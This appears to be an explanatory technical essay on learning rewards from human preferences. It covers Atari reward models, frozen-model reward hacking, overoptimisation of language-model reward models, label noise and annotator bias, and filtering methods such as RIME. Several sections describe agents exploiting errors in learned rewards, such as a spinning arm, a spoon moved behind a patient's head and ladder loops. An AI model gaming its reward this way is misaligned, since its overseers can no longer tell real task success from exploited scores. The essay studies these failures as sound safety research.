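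On Atari, the Breakout model mostly responded to the ball, while the Seaquest model responded to the score display. This is because Seaquest updates the displayed score as soon as the agent earns a point, but Breakout updates it one step later, too late for the model to use it as a shortcut. The Seaquest result supports the decision by Ibarz and colleagues to cover the score.

Neither finding predicted how well an agent would perform. In a grid with two goals, the model's reward values were badly wrong, but agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from Seaquest, the learned reward became much noisier and the return of the agent trained on it fell from 712 to 540, but the return of an agent trained on the true reward fell even more, from 1,746 to 934. Saliency maps also don't distinguish changes in the output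 that can affect an agent's behavior, such as swapping the rewards of the two best states, from changes that don't, such as doubling all rewards.

The checks still help identify where a model would fail. For example, if the grid contained an object that made all the goals disappear, the learned reward would lead the agent to it.

### Measuring fit without a true reward

EPIC, DARD and STARC can compare two learned rewards, but they measure correctness only if one of the two is the true reward. For real tasks, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and placing more trust in a large group of models that agree. This helps only if the models make different mistakes, because models trained on the same mistaken labels could agree closely and all be wrong.

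The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a reward function with human judgments directly. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, have a person rank several trajectories, rank them again by their return under the reward function, and count the pairs on which the rankings agree ($P$) and disagree ($Q$). If $X_0$ pairs are tied only under the reward function and $Y_0$ only in the person's ranking, the coefficient is

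$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five of six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

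This example also suggests a way to learn how large rewards are, which comparisons of single clips convey poorly. If a safe trip earns 10 and staying parked earns 0, someone who prefers staying parked to a trip with a one-in-ten risk of crashing implies that the reward for a crash must be below -90.

Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only when the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, and the proof assumes that play never ends. Atari clips begin in different situations and last 1.7 seconds, so a coefficient calculated on them could be lower for a reward model whose shaping is harmless.

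In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the target in 63 per cent of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20 per cent if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the two groups had only six and five people and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points.

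The 2026 paper also trains reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient instead of minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss. On three simulated tasks, these models did as well as or better than those trained with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The coefficient is also replacing agent training as a test of reward-learning methods. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill present a method that learns a reward from preferences between imagined trajectories. They tested it on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, where training an agent is resource-intensive. For each task, they ranked 500 trajectories under the learned and the true reward. When a language model labelled the preferences from a realistic description of the goal, the coefficient on one insulin objective was 0.85,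 compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly. On one traffic objective, the new method's coefficient was close to zero, lower than that of the directly written reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the coefficient tests how a reward ranks all the trajectories, not just the few that a trained agent produces. But their 500 trajectories come from agents trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the learned reward might behave in ways that none of these trajectories contain, as the agents trained on Mirage did, so a high coefficient can't fully replace training an agent.

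The same problem affects accuracy benchmarks for the reward models that train language models. In these benchmarks, people have chosen the better answer in each pair, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives that answer the higher reward. If there are no ties, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 90 per cent corresponds to a coefficient of 0.8.

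Two reward models with this accuracy can have very different effects. One might err only on pairs of nearly equal answers, which would do little harm. The other might wrongly prefer long, empty answers, and a language model trained on it would learn to write them. The benchmark could show this difference only if it reported accuracy separately for the kinds of answer that training is likely to produce.

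## What happens when the reward model is frozen

A new agent should learn more easily from a reward model that already fits the game well, because it would get useful rewards from its first step. The original agent had to start with a barely trained model. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in all nine games. They took the reward model from the best run with the full labelling schedule, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

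The new agents did not score significantly higher in any game than the agents that had trained together with their reward model. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they scored much lower. In the training curves, the predicted reward rises sharply while the game score collapses. This is reward hacking, because the new agents had found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but a low game score.

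The comparison should have favoured the frozen models, because each came from the best of three runs. The three games with the worst results are also the ones the researchers added because they are hard to explore, and in two of them most labels are ties.

### Why a new agent finds the errors

The labels cover only the kinds of situation that the first agent visited, so the reward model's predictions elsewhere are guesses, some too high and some too low. An agent that maximises predicted reward learns to reach the situations where the predictions are too high, so even a few large overestimates can determine its behaviour. The agent can therefore behave badly even when the reward model fits earlier play well.

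The first agent also had less opportunity to exploit any one version of the model, because it trained on each version for 100,000 steps before new labels changed the rewards. The new agent trained on a single version for 500 times as long.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the exploits to the reward models' poorer fit over short sequences, which can lead to badly timed rewards that an agent can abuse in some games.

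In an invented example, a figure climbs a ladder to fetch a key, which earns 1 point and reappears after 100 steps. The first agent always takes the key after reaching the top rung, so the reward model learns to give 1 point for reaching that rung and nothing for the key itself. A new agent then discovers that it can earn this reward repeatedly by stepping down and up again.

| Behaviour over 1,000 steps | Predicted reward | True reward |
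|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key every 100 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Step on and off the top rung | 500 | 0 |

The model's totals are perfect on the first agent's play. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop's predicted return is about 50, counted from its first reward, while the predicted return for fetching keys is about 1.6. The early reward would be harmless potential shaping if the model subtracted it whenever the figure stepped down. The first agent never stepped down, however, so no label trained the model to do that.

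### How online labelling repairs the reward

With online labelling, the annotator sees the exploit in the clips. Suppose the agent in the example now sometimes steps down. One clip shows three arrivals on the top rung and no key, and another shows one arrival followed by the key. The model predicts totals of 3 and 1, but the annotator prefers the second clip, so training lowers the predicted reward for arriving. Comparing the first clip with one where nothing happens would also help, because the synthetic annotator would call it a tie.

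Ibarz and colleagues compare this process to adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs chosen to fool it. Here the agent finds those inputs and the annotator supplies the corrections. The algorithm also recomputes the rewards in the replay buffer, so a correction applies to the agent's stored exploits as well as its new play.

The repair depends on when the exploit appears and how common it is. Both clips in a pair come from the same iteration, so a label can mark the exploit as worse than other play only if exactly one clip contains it. If a share $p$ of clips contains the exploit, a share $2p(1-p)$ of pairs meets this condition. The table applies this formula to the full labelling schedule.

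| Share of clips with the exploit | Useful pairs in the first iteration (53 labels) | Useful pairs in the last iteration (5 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 26.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Late in training, a rare exploit may go unlabelled for a million steps. An exploit that the agent uses constantly is just as hard to correct, because nearly every label is then a comparison between two clips of the same exploit.

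Another reason to catch an exploit early is that the allowance for random answers weakens labels that contradict a confident prediction. When the model's totals for two clips differ by 2 in the wrong direction, a label keeps about two thirds of its effect. Once the agent loops constantly, a clip contains about 12 arrivals and its total differs from that of a clip with the key by about 11, so the label has almost no effect. The penalty on large predictions would still pull the reward down, but it doesn't depend on what the annotator thinks of the loop.

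This delay fits what Ibarz and colleagues saw during online training. In some runs, especially when some labels were wrong, the score dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, then recovered. Delays would be longer with human annotators, who labelled clips less often.

### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues had already run a related test in their 2017 study. When they collected all the labels at the beginning of training instead of spreading them out, the agents did poorly. The Atari results are averages over three runs with 5,500 synthetic labels, and the robot results are averages over five runs with 700 labels.

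In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. This probably happened because an untrained player loses nearly every point, so its clips show many misses and very few points won, and the reward model learned only half of the task. Christiano and colleagues explain more generally that the agent's behaviour changes during training, and a reward model trained on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

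The 2017 reward model had no labels on skilled play. The frozen 2018 models came from complete runs and had labels on everything from the agent's first attempts to its best play. New agents still reached situations those labels did not cover, so labels that cover one agent's progress well are not enough for another agent.

### Does online labelling prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. They conclude that keeping a person in the loop "is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". The results in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye support this, since joint training did much better and its drops in performance were temporary. The frozen model caused no comparable collapse in the other six games, so those results are little evidence of whether online labels prevented one.

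The experiment also stopped the labels and replaced the agent at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. A better test would train a new agent on the finished reward model while labelling continued. If that agent started to exploit the model and then recovered, the recovery would clearly be due to the labels. The 2017 test comes closer to isolating the effect of labelling because it varied only the timing of the labels, but the clips it gave the reward model were far less varied.

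The evidence is also limited, because each game has only one frozen reward model and the published curves show one training run per game. Another of the three models might have been more or less robust. Most of the online runs used the synthetic annotator, which labels immediately and without mistakes. In the runs with human labels, some agents fell into repetitive, useless behaviour even though labelling continued.

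Online labelling can only correct behaviour that the annotator dislikes. In Seaquest, the labels did little to reward surfacing for air, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped. The claim holds best when narrowed to say that frequent, accurate labels seem to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the reward model for long, at least in three games.

### Retraining on simulated robots and grids

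The frozen-model test took up half a page of the 2018 paper, but McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) made it the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has really learned a policy rather than a reward function, and that the reward was only an aid to training. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different network, but not to someone who needs one agent for one environment and can discard the reward afterwards.

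Their main experiment used the simulated running robot Half Cheetah and 2,000 synthetic comparisons. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, up to a total of 8 million steps, without changing the number of labels. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five new agents on each one. When the first agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse.

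McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mainly on clips of good running may give poor guidance to a new agent. In their example, most clips from a run with 8 million steps show fast running, while those from a run with 1 million steps range from bad to good. They did not test this explanation separately, and the effect did not appear in a small grid, where longer training made the learned reward less accurate by EPIC distance but did not hurt new agents.

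If the same trade-off exists on Atari, the most successful run may not have produced the best reward model for training a new agent. But the explanation fits Atari less well, because the 2018 schedule collected many of its labels early and never deleted any.

A second experiment used a grid of two rooms, with reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents rarely visited the outer room, so the learned reward there was mostly a guess. With a single reward model, some new agents did substantially better than the first agent, but almost as many did substantially worse and received almost no reward. With the average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the first. The models' accidental high predictions were in different places, so averaging reduced them below the real reward. The first agents performed about the same with one model as with five.

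Ibarz and colleagues dropped the 2017 ensemble because it did not help them choose clips. McKinney and colleagues' result raises the possibility that the ensemble would have protected new agents from failing on Atari, a benefit that would not show up in the original agents' scores. McKinney and colleagues warn that their tasks were simple and that the Atari failures may have another cause.

### High accuracy, wrong reward

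More labels don't necessarily solve the problem. Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained reward models on 52,326 error-free comparisons in three simulated robot tasks. They made the training data by adding random actions to an expert's behavior. Once the reward models were finished, they used them to train agents. The table compares these agents with agents trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

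| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The agents optimized the learned reward successfully, earning more of it than agents trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, their predicted return was 45.0 and their true return was −42.7, compared with 3.4 and −5.6 for the agents trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the arm spun much faster than anything in that data, so its predicted reward was large.

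The feeding robot is a real example of the problem illustrated by the invented ladder. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which works until the spoon reaches the mouth. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and the predicted reward keeps rising, so the robot moves the spoon behind the patient's head.

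A larger reward model made the mismatch worse in one comparison. On its training data, its EPIC distance to the true reward was 0.210, slightly better than the smaller model's 0.233. On situations agents reached during reinforcement learning, its distance was 0.707, compared with 0.598 for the smaller model.

Tien and colleagues also tried online labelling. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with one another and with the original data, and continued training both the reward model and the agent. The reward model still predicted preferences accurately, but the agent performed badly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and the original data may have outweighed the new comparisons. Even so, the result counts against a general claim that online labels fix a learned reward.

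More labels may not fix some errors. In the scratching task, the reward model failed even with more data, a larger network and all the necessary information in its input. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicates whether the robot has scratched the itch.

### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers who train language models use the term overoptimisation for a similar pattern, in which training on a learned reward past some point lowers the true reward. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised language models against these smaller models.

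They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and the original model. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The true reward is back at its starting level when $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, for example, the reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and all the improvement has gone when $d$ is 7.4.

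Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so true reward held up for longer. More labels also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats this study as its closest empirical predecessor and notes that the study found no explicit law for the number of labels. The 2026 paper also cites a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a reward model.

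A common safeguard is to penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early and did not raise the true reward reached at a given distance from that point, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on robots, using a network that recognised unfamiliar situations. The agents did even worse because they learned to exploit that network too.

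### Updating the reward model in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels periodically. Suppose training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and distances add up, each round contributes $\frac{d}{k}(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k})$, and the total is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

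The benefit is therefore $\beta d\log k$. With the example values and $d=5$, one round gives a true reward of 0.98 and four rounds give 4.4. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula must fail for very short rounds, and Gao and colleagues did not test it with repeated training.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model with 410 million parameters for four rounds. In each round, they had the latest language model answer 1,000 prompts, had a reward model with 7 billion parameters label the answers, and trained a new, small reward model on the labels. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

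Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round as the reward models improved. For most methods the gains became small after three rounds, and every configuration still showed some overoptimisation after four. The diminishing gains are consistent with the logarithm in Gao and colleagues' formula, but the fact that the reward models improved suggests that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not stay constant.

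Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, which supports Ibarz and colleagues' decision to keep every label. Continuing with the same agent after each update, as they also did, looks riskier. When Wolf and colleagues carried the trained language model into the next round, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model was more robust but left less room for optimisation. The Atari agents did recover from their temporary drops, perhaps because exploits had less time to become established in their 500 short rounds than in the language model's four long ones.

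How the pairs are chosen also affects the repair. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare each trajectory of the current agent with one from a separate reference policy, which may be mediocre but doesn't exploit the reward. This avoids comparing two trajectories that use the same exploit. Their method learns a correction to add to a human-written reward. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high somewhere.

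On tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method matched or beat all the alternatives, including learning a reward from preferences alone, and needed substantially fewer labels. The labels were synthetic, and the method requires a reference policy. For Atari, the expert demonstrations could have served as the reference throughout training, but Ibarz and colleagues paired them with the agent's clips only at the start.

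## Label errors and human annotators

Human annotators sometimes contradict the game score, which the synthetic annotator never does. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the mislabelling rate in their human experiments at 5 to 10 per cent. To measure the harm from such errors, they made the synthetic annotator give wrong labels at several fixed rates. As in the human experiments, these runs used demonstrations and the full labelling schedule but no automatic labels.

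At the rates seen in human annotators, label errors had only a minor effect on scores in most games, but they significantly lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game of the agent trained on human labels. They are a much less likely explanation for the low scores with human labels in Breakout and Pong.

### What random flips do to the reward

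The reward model's allowance for random answers amounts to assuming that 5 per cent of decided labels are flipped. Suppose the real share is $q$, and take a large group of similar pairs in which the first clip is always truly better. The first clip then wins a share $1-q$ of the labels, and the loss is lowest when the model's corrected probability equals that share:

$$0.9\,\hat P+0.05=1-q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat P=\frac{0.95-q}{0.9}.$$

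If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, $\hat P$ is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944, and the clips' predicted totals differ by the log-odds, $\log(0.944/0.056)$, or about 2.8. This difference is finite whenever the flip rate exceeds the assumed 5 per cent, but with perfect labels it has no limit.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates. The last column gives the most information a decided label can carry, which is 1 bit when there are no errors.

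| Share of labels flipped | Fitted difference with the correction | Fitted difference without it | Bits per label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No finite value | 2.9 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.53 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Flips shrink preferences towards a coin toss but don't reverse them. If the first clip would win a share $p$ of the labels without errors, it wins

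$$p'=\tfrac12+(1-2q)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

with them. As long as $q$ is below one half, the better clip still wins more often than it loses. Since the agent's best policy doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, and the reward model's output is rescaled anyway, uniform shrinkage would do no harm.

The shrinkage is not quite uniform. If clip A is better than B and B is better than C, with every pair compared equally often and 10 per cent of labels flipped, each comparison on its own would give a difference of 2.8. But if A is 2.8 above B and B is 2.8 above C, A must be 5.7 above C, which is more than the comparison of A with C would give. The best compromise has gaps of about 2.7 between A and B, 2.7 between B and C, and 5.4 between A and C, which preserves the order with little distortion.

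These flips also provide no information about the size of the true differences, because the annotator errs equally often on close pairs and clear ones.

All of this describes what happens with plenty of labels. With few labels, luck matters, and the network can also memorise individual mistakes.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge suffers most

If 80 per cent of the pairs in a game with sparse rewards are ties, only 1,360 of the 6,800 labels in the full schedule favour one clip, and flipping 10 per cent of those makes 136 wrong. The error rate is the same as in any other game, but the reward learned for each important event depends on far fewer labels. An event that occurs in one clip in a thousand separates the two clips in only about 14 pairs. In roughly one run in six, three or more of those 14 labels would be wrong, and three wrong labels would cut the fitted difference from 2.8 to about 1.5.

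What happens to the ties could matter even more. Swapping the two numbers in an indifferent label leaves it unchanged, so a mistake on a tie has to mean something else, such as picking a clip at random. The paper does not specify how, or whether, the experiment corrupted ties. If 10 per cent of them did become random choices, the numbers would look like this:

| | Sparse game, 80% ties | Dense game, 10% ties |
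|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 1,224 | 5,508 |
| Flipped choices | 136 | 612 |
| Random choices on what should be ties | 544 | 68 |
| Correct share of all choices | 64% | 89% |

The random choices favour no particular screen on average, but a network that partly memorises them will give small false rewards to ordinary screens. An agent can collect these rewards at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a false reward of 0.02 per step is worth 2 to an agent that stays where it is, while a true reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth 0.37. Small false rewards have much less influence in Breakout, where the agent scores every few seconds.

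### Random errors and systematic differences

A mislabelling rate doesn't show whether the errors are random. Two annotators could each contradict the game score in 5 per cent of labels. One slips at random on 5 per cent of every kind of pair, while the other errs only on one event, which separates the clips in 5 per cent of pairs and which this annotator always gets backwards. The reward model learns the right order from the first annotator, but it learns from the second to penalise something the game rewards, or to reward something the game penalises, and every further label reinforces the mistake. The allowance for random answers doesn't help, because the second annotator's answers are consistent.

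Ibarz and colleagues describe the human errors as random mistakes, but they don't explain how they counted these errors. If they compared labels with the game score, the 5 to 10 per cent error rate would also include cases where the annotator deliberately preferred the lower-scoring clip. The experiment with flipped labels would then overstate random error and leave out systematic disagreement with the score.

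### The contractors and their guide

The annotators were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and they received the same kind of instructions as in the 2017 study. Those instructions, which Christiano and colleagues print in full, tell contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen". A short guide then lists good and bad play in each game:

- **Beamrider:** shooting enemy ships is good, and getting shot is very bad.
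- **Breakout:** hit the ball with the paddle, break the coloured blocks, and don't let the ball fall off the bottom.
- **Enduro:** pass as many cars as possible, and don't get passed.
- **Pong:** knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle is good, and letting it past your own is bad.
- **Seaquest:** shoot fish and enemy submarines and pick up divers. Running out of air or getting hit is very bad.

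The guide also classes a clip that shows the player dying as "definitely bad", but a clip that starts after the death as average play. Contractors were to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including whether it had more lives or had reached a later level. The guide has no entries for Hero, Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, which were not among the 2017 games, and the 2018 paper doesn't print any instructions specific to them.

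For the human experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations with either the full or the half labelling schedule. They ran each human condition once and each synthetic condition three times. The annotators also labelled in batches about six hours apart, so a difference from the synthetic runs could come from late labels or chance as well as from the annotators' judgment.

### Where people and the score disagreed

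In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator's habit of punishing deaths made the agent passive. If the annotator followed the 2017 rule, these labels were correct under the instructions. The effect was probably so strong because almost nothing else happens in the clips. A clip of the figure standing still ties with most other clips and beats every clip with a death, so standing still does well in the comparisons overall. Fetching the key would do better, but few clips show it.

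In Pong and Breakout, where the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, the agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart offered an easy hit. The Breakout guide may have encouraged this preference, since it lists hitting the ball first. The Pong guide mentions only points won and lost, so the annotators seem to have added the preference themselves in that game. Many pairs of 1.7-second clips contain no point, and people naturally prefer the clip with a hit, whereas the synthetic annotator would call such a pair a tie.

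More human labels did significantly improve the agent's score in Pong, so the bias didn't make them useless.

Ibarz and colleagues found in the labels that the human annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. One might have expected people to do better than the synthetic annotator in games that are hard to explore, because a person can reward a promising direction before the agent has scored anything. Ibarz and colleagues cite earlier work by MacGlashan and colleagues, who argued that people are bad at shaping rewards.

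A learned reward can create a pit, where an agent expects more reward from staying put than from moving on. Suppose an annotator prefers clips in which the figure approaches a door, and the reward model learns to give 0.1 for every step near it. An agent that stays beside the door can expect a return of 10. If it walks through, it loses that reward and enters a room that nobody has labelled yet. Potential shaping would give no reward for staying by the door, but comparisons of short clips don't ensure that the learned reward has this property. Demonstrations don't create pits in the same way, because they show the agent a complete route.

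Reward shaping by annotators can also help. Beamrider was the only game in which human labels beat synthetic ones, and Ibarz and colleagues think this is probably because the annotator unintentionally shaped the reward. The effect is clearer in the 2017 study, where human feedback did significantly better than synthetic feedback on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task's own reward function already included a handwritten bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

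### What people's labels are worth

In most of the Atari games in the 2017 study, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. On the simulated robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. Each result with human labels came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight robot tasks.

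Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels fell short on Atari: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, and an uneven pace of labelling, which concentrated labels on narrow parts of the game. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

Disagreement between annotators looks like random error in the data, even though each person may be consistent. If seven contractors in ten prefer clips with ball contact and the other three care only about points, the labels appear to have a 30 per cent error rate on pairs where the two groups differ. The model then learns a weaker version of the majority's preference. Treating the minority's labels as errors would be a mistake if that group understood the task better. Xue and colleagues (2023) explicitly model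 such differences when training simulated robots from many people's preferences. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RIME* that this approach needs about 100 times as many labels as they used in their own experiments.

### Simulated annotators with different faults

Flipped labels are only one way to imitate human error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with a perfect annotator and five flawed ones, each with a single fault:

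| Annotator | How it departs from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Stoc | Chooses at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Flips 10 per cent of its choices, however clear the pair |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Equal | Calls a pair a tie if the rewards are close |
| Skip | Refuses to judge a pair if neither clip earns much |

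Stoc makes the wrong choice in 27 per cent of pairs when the clips' true total rewards differ by 1, but in less than 1 per cent when they differ by 5. Myopic gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the step after it, so the first step of a 25-step clip has only 8 per cent of the weight of the last. The thresholds for Equal and Skip are a tenth of the current agent's average reward over a clip-length stretch, so they rise as the agent improves. Mistake never corrupts a tie in this benchmark, whereas the Atari experiment leaves it unclear whether ties can be corrupted.

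Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per condition. One method was PEBBLE, which recomputes stored rewards whenever the reward model changes, and the other was an updated version of the 2017 method. Both methods did fairly well with the Equal and Skip annotators but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged robot, the hardest of the walking tasks, Equal and Skip even led to better agents than the perfect annotator. A forced choice between two nearly identical clips is correct by the true reward but apparently unhelpful, much like the one-point differences in Enduro, so a person who calls such a pair a tie may be giving the better label.

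Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which they attribute to the two Atari studies, and found only marginal gains on a walking task with the Mistake annotator. This result is not evidence against the correction the Atari studies used, because the two methods work differently. Smoothing changes labels of 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, while the Atari studies changed the model's prediction instead. When a label contradicts the model and the totals differ by 5, smoothing reduces the size of the gradient only from 0.99 to 0.94, while the Atari correction reduces it to 0.11. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, smoothing lowers the fitted difference from 2.2 to 1.8, while the correction raises it to 2.8.

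The benchmark is a limited guide to Atari because all four tasks have dense rewards and give the agent exact measurements instead of images, unlike Montezuma's Revenge. Each annotator also has only one fault at a time, while a person may have all of them.

### Filtering out suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues try to identify and remove wrong labels. Their method, RIME, relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a label that the model fits very badly early in training is more likely to be wrong.

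The threshold comes from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives the wrong choice at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. If the label is flipped, its loss is at least

$$-\log\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)\approx-\log\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

With $\rho=0.2$, for example, a flipped label has a loss of at least 1.7. RIME calculates $\rho$ from the labels it accepted as correct in the previous update. It then adds a margin to the minimum loss, because reinforcement learning is unstable and a correct label on unfamiliar behaviour can also have a high loss. The margin starts at three standard deviations of the losses and shrinks to one. If the standard deviation is 0.5, RIME at first excludes labels whose choice the model gives a probability below 4 per cent, and later those below 11 per cent.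 If the probability is below 0.1 per cent, RIME instead reverses the label and trains on it.

A filter like this needs a reasonably accurate reward model from the start, since a bad one would discard correct labels and get worse. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to predict PEBBLE's exploration reward, so that its initial predictions are better than random.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with other remedies on simulated robots when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. All the remedies were added to PEBBLE. Two of them replace the usual loss with one that has an upper limit, so that a single wrong label can't dominate. The Atari correction has the same purpose. Another remedy, adaptive denoising training (ADT), drops a growing share of the labels with the highest loss. The first two columns show average return, and the last two show the success rate.

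| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| With mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| With truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| With ADT | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Filtering worked best, and label smoothing again did almost nothing. RIME clearly beat ADT only on Walker and perhaps Hammer, where RIME's standard deviation was 42 percentage points. The setup also favoured ADT, because Cheng and colleagues capped the share it drops at 30 per cent, exactly the true error rate, which nobody would know with human annotators.

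Three methods designed to need fewer labels all did worse than plain PEBBLE on every task, averaged over five error rates up to 30 per cent. On Walker, for example, SURF scored 211 and PEBBLE scored 692. SURF trains partly on labels that the reward model generates, which probably amplifies the effect of wrong labels.

### Where filtering fails

RIME does not remove the need for more labels. When Cheng and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed, its performance held up fairly well at an error rate of 20 per cent but collapsed at 30 per cent.

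| Task | Labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 30% flipped, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button press | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

The information in the labels falls in the same way. A label carries at most 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10 per cent and 0.12 bits at 30 per cent, so making up the loss would take more than four times as many labels. On Hammer, the main experiments used 80,000 labels at the 30 per cent rate, four times as many as at the lowest rates.

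Five students with no background in robotics judged clips of a one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Almost 40 per cent of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 of these labels, and it did significantly better than PEBBLE.

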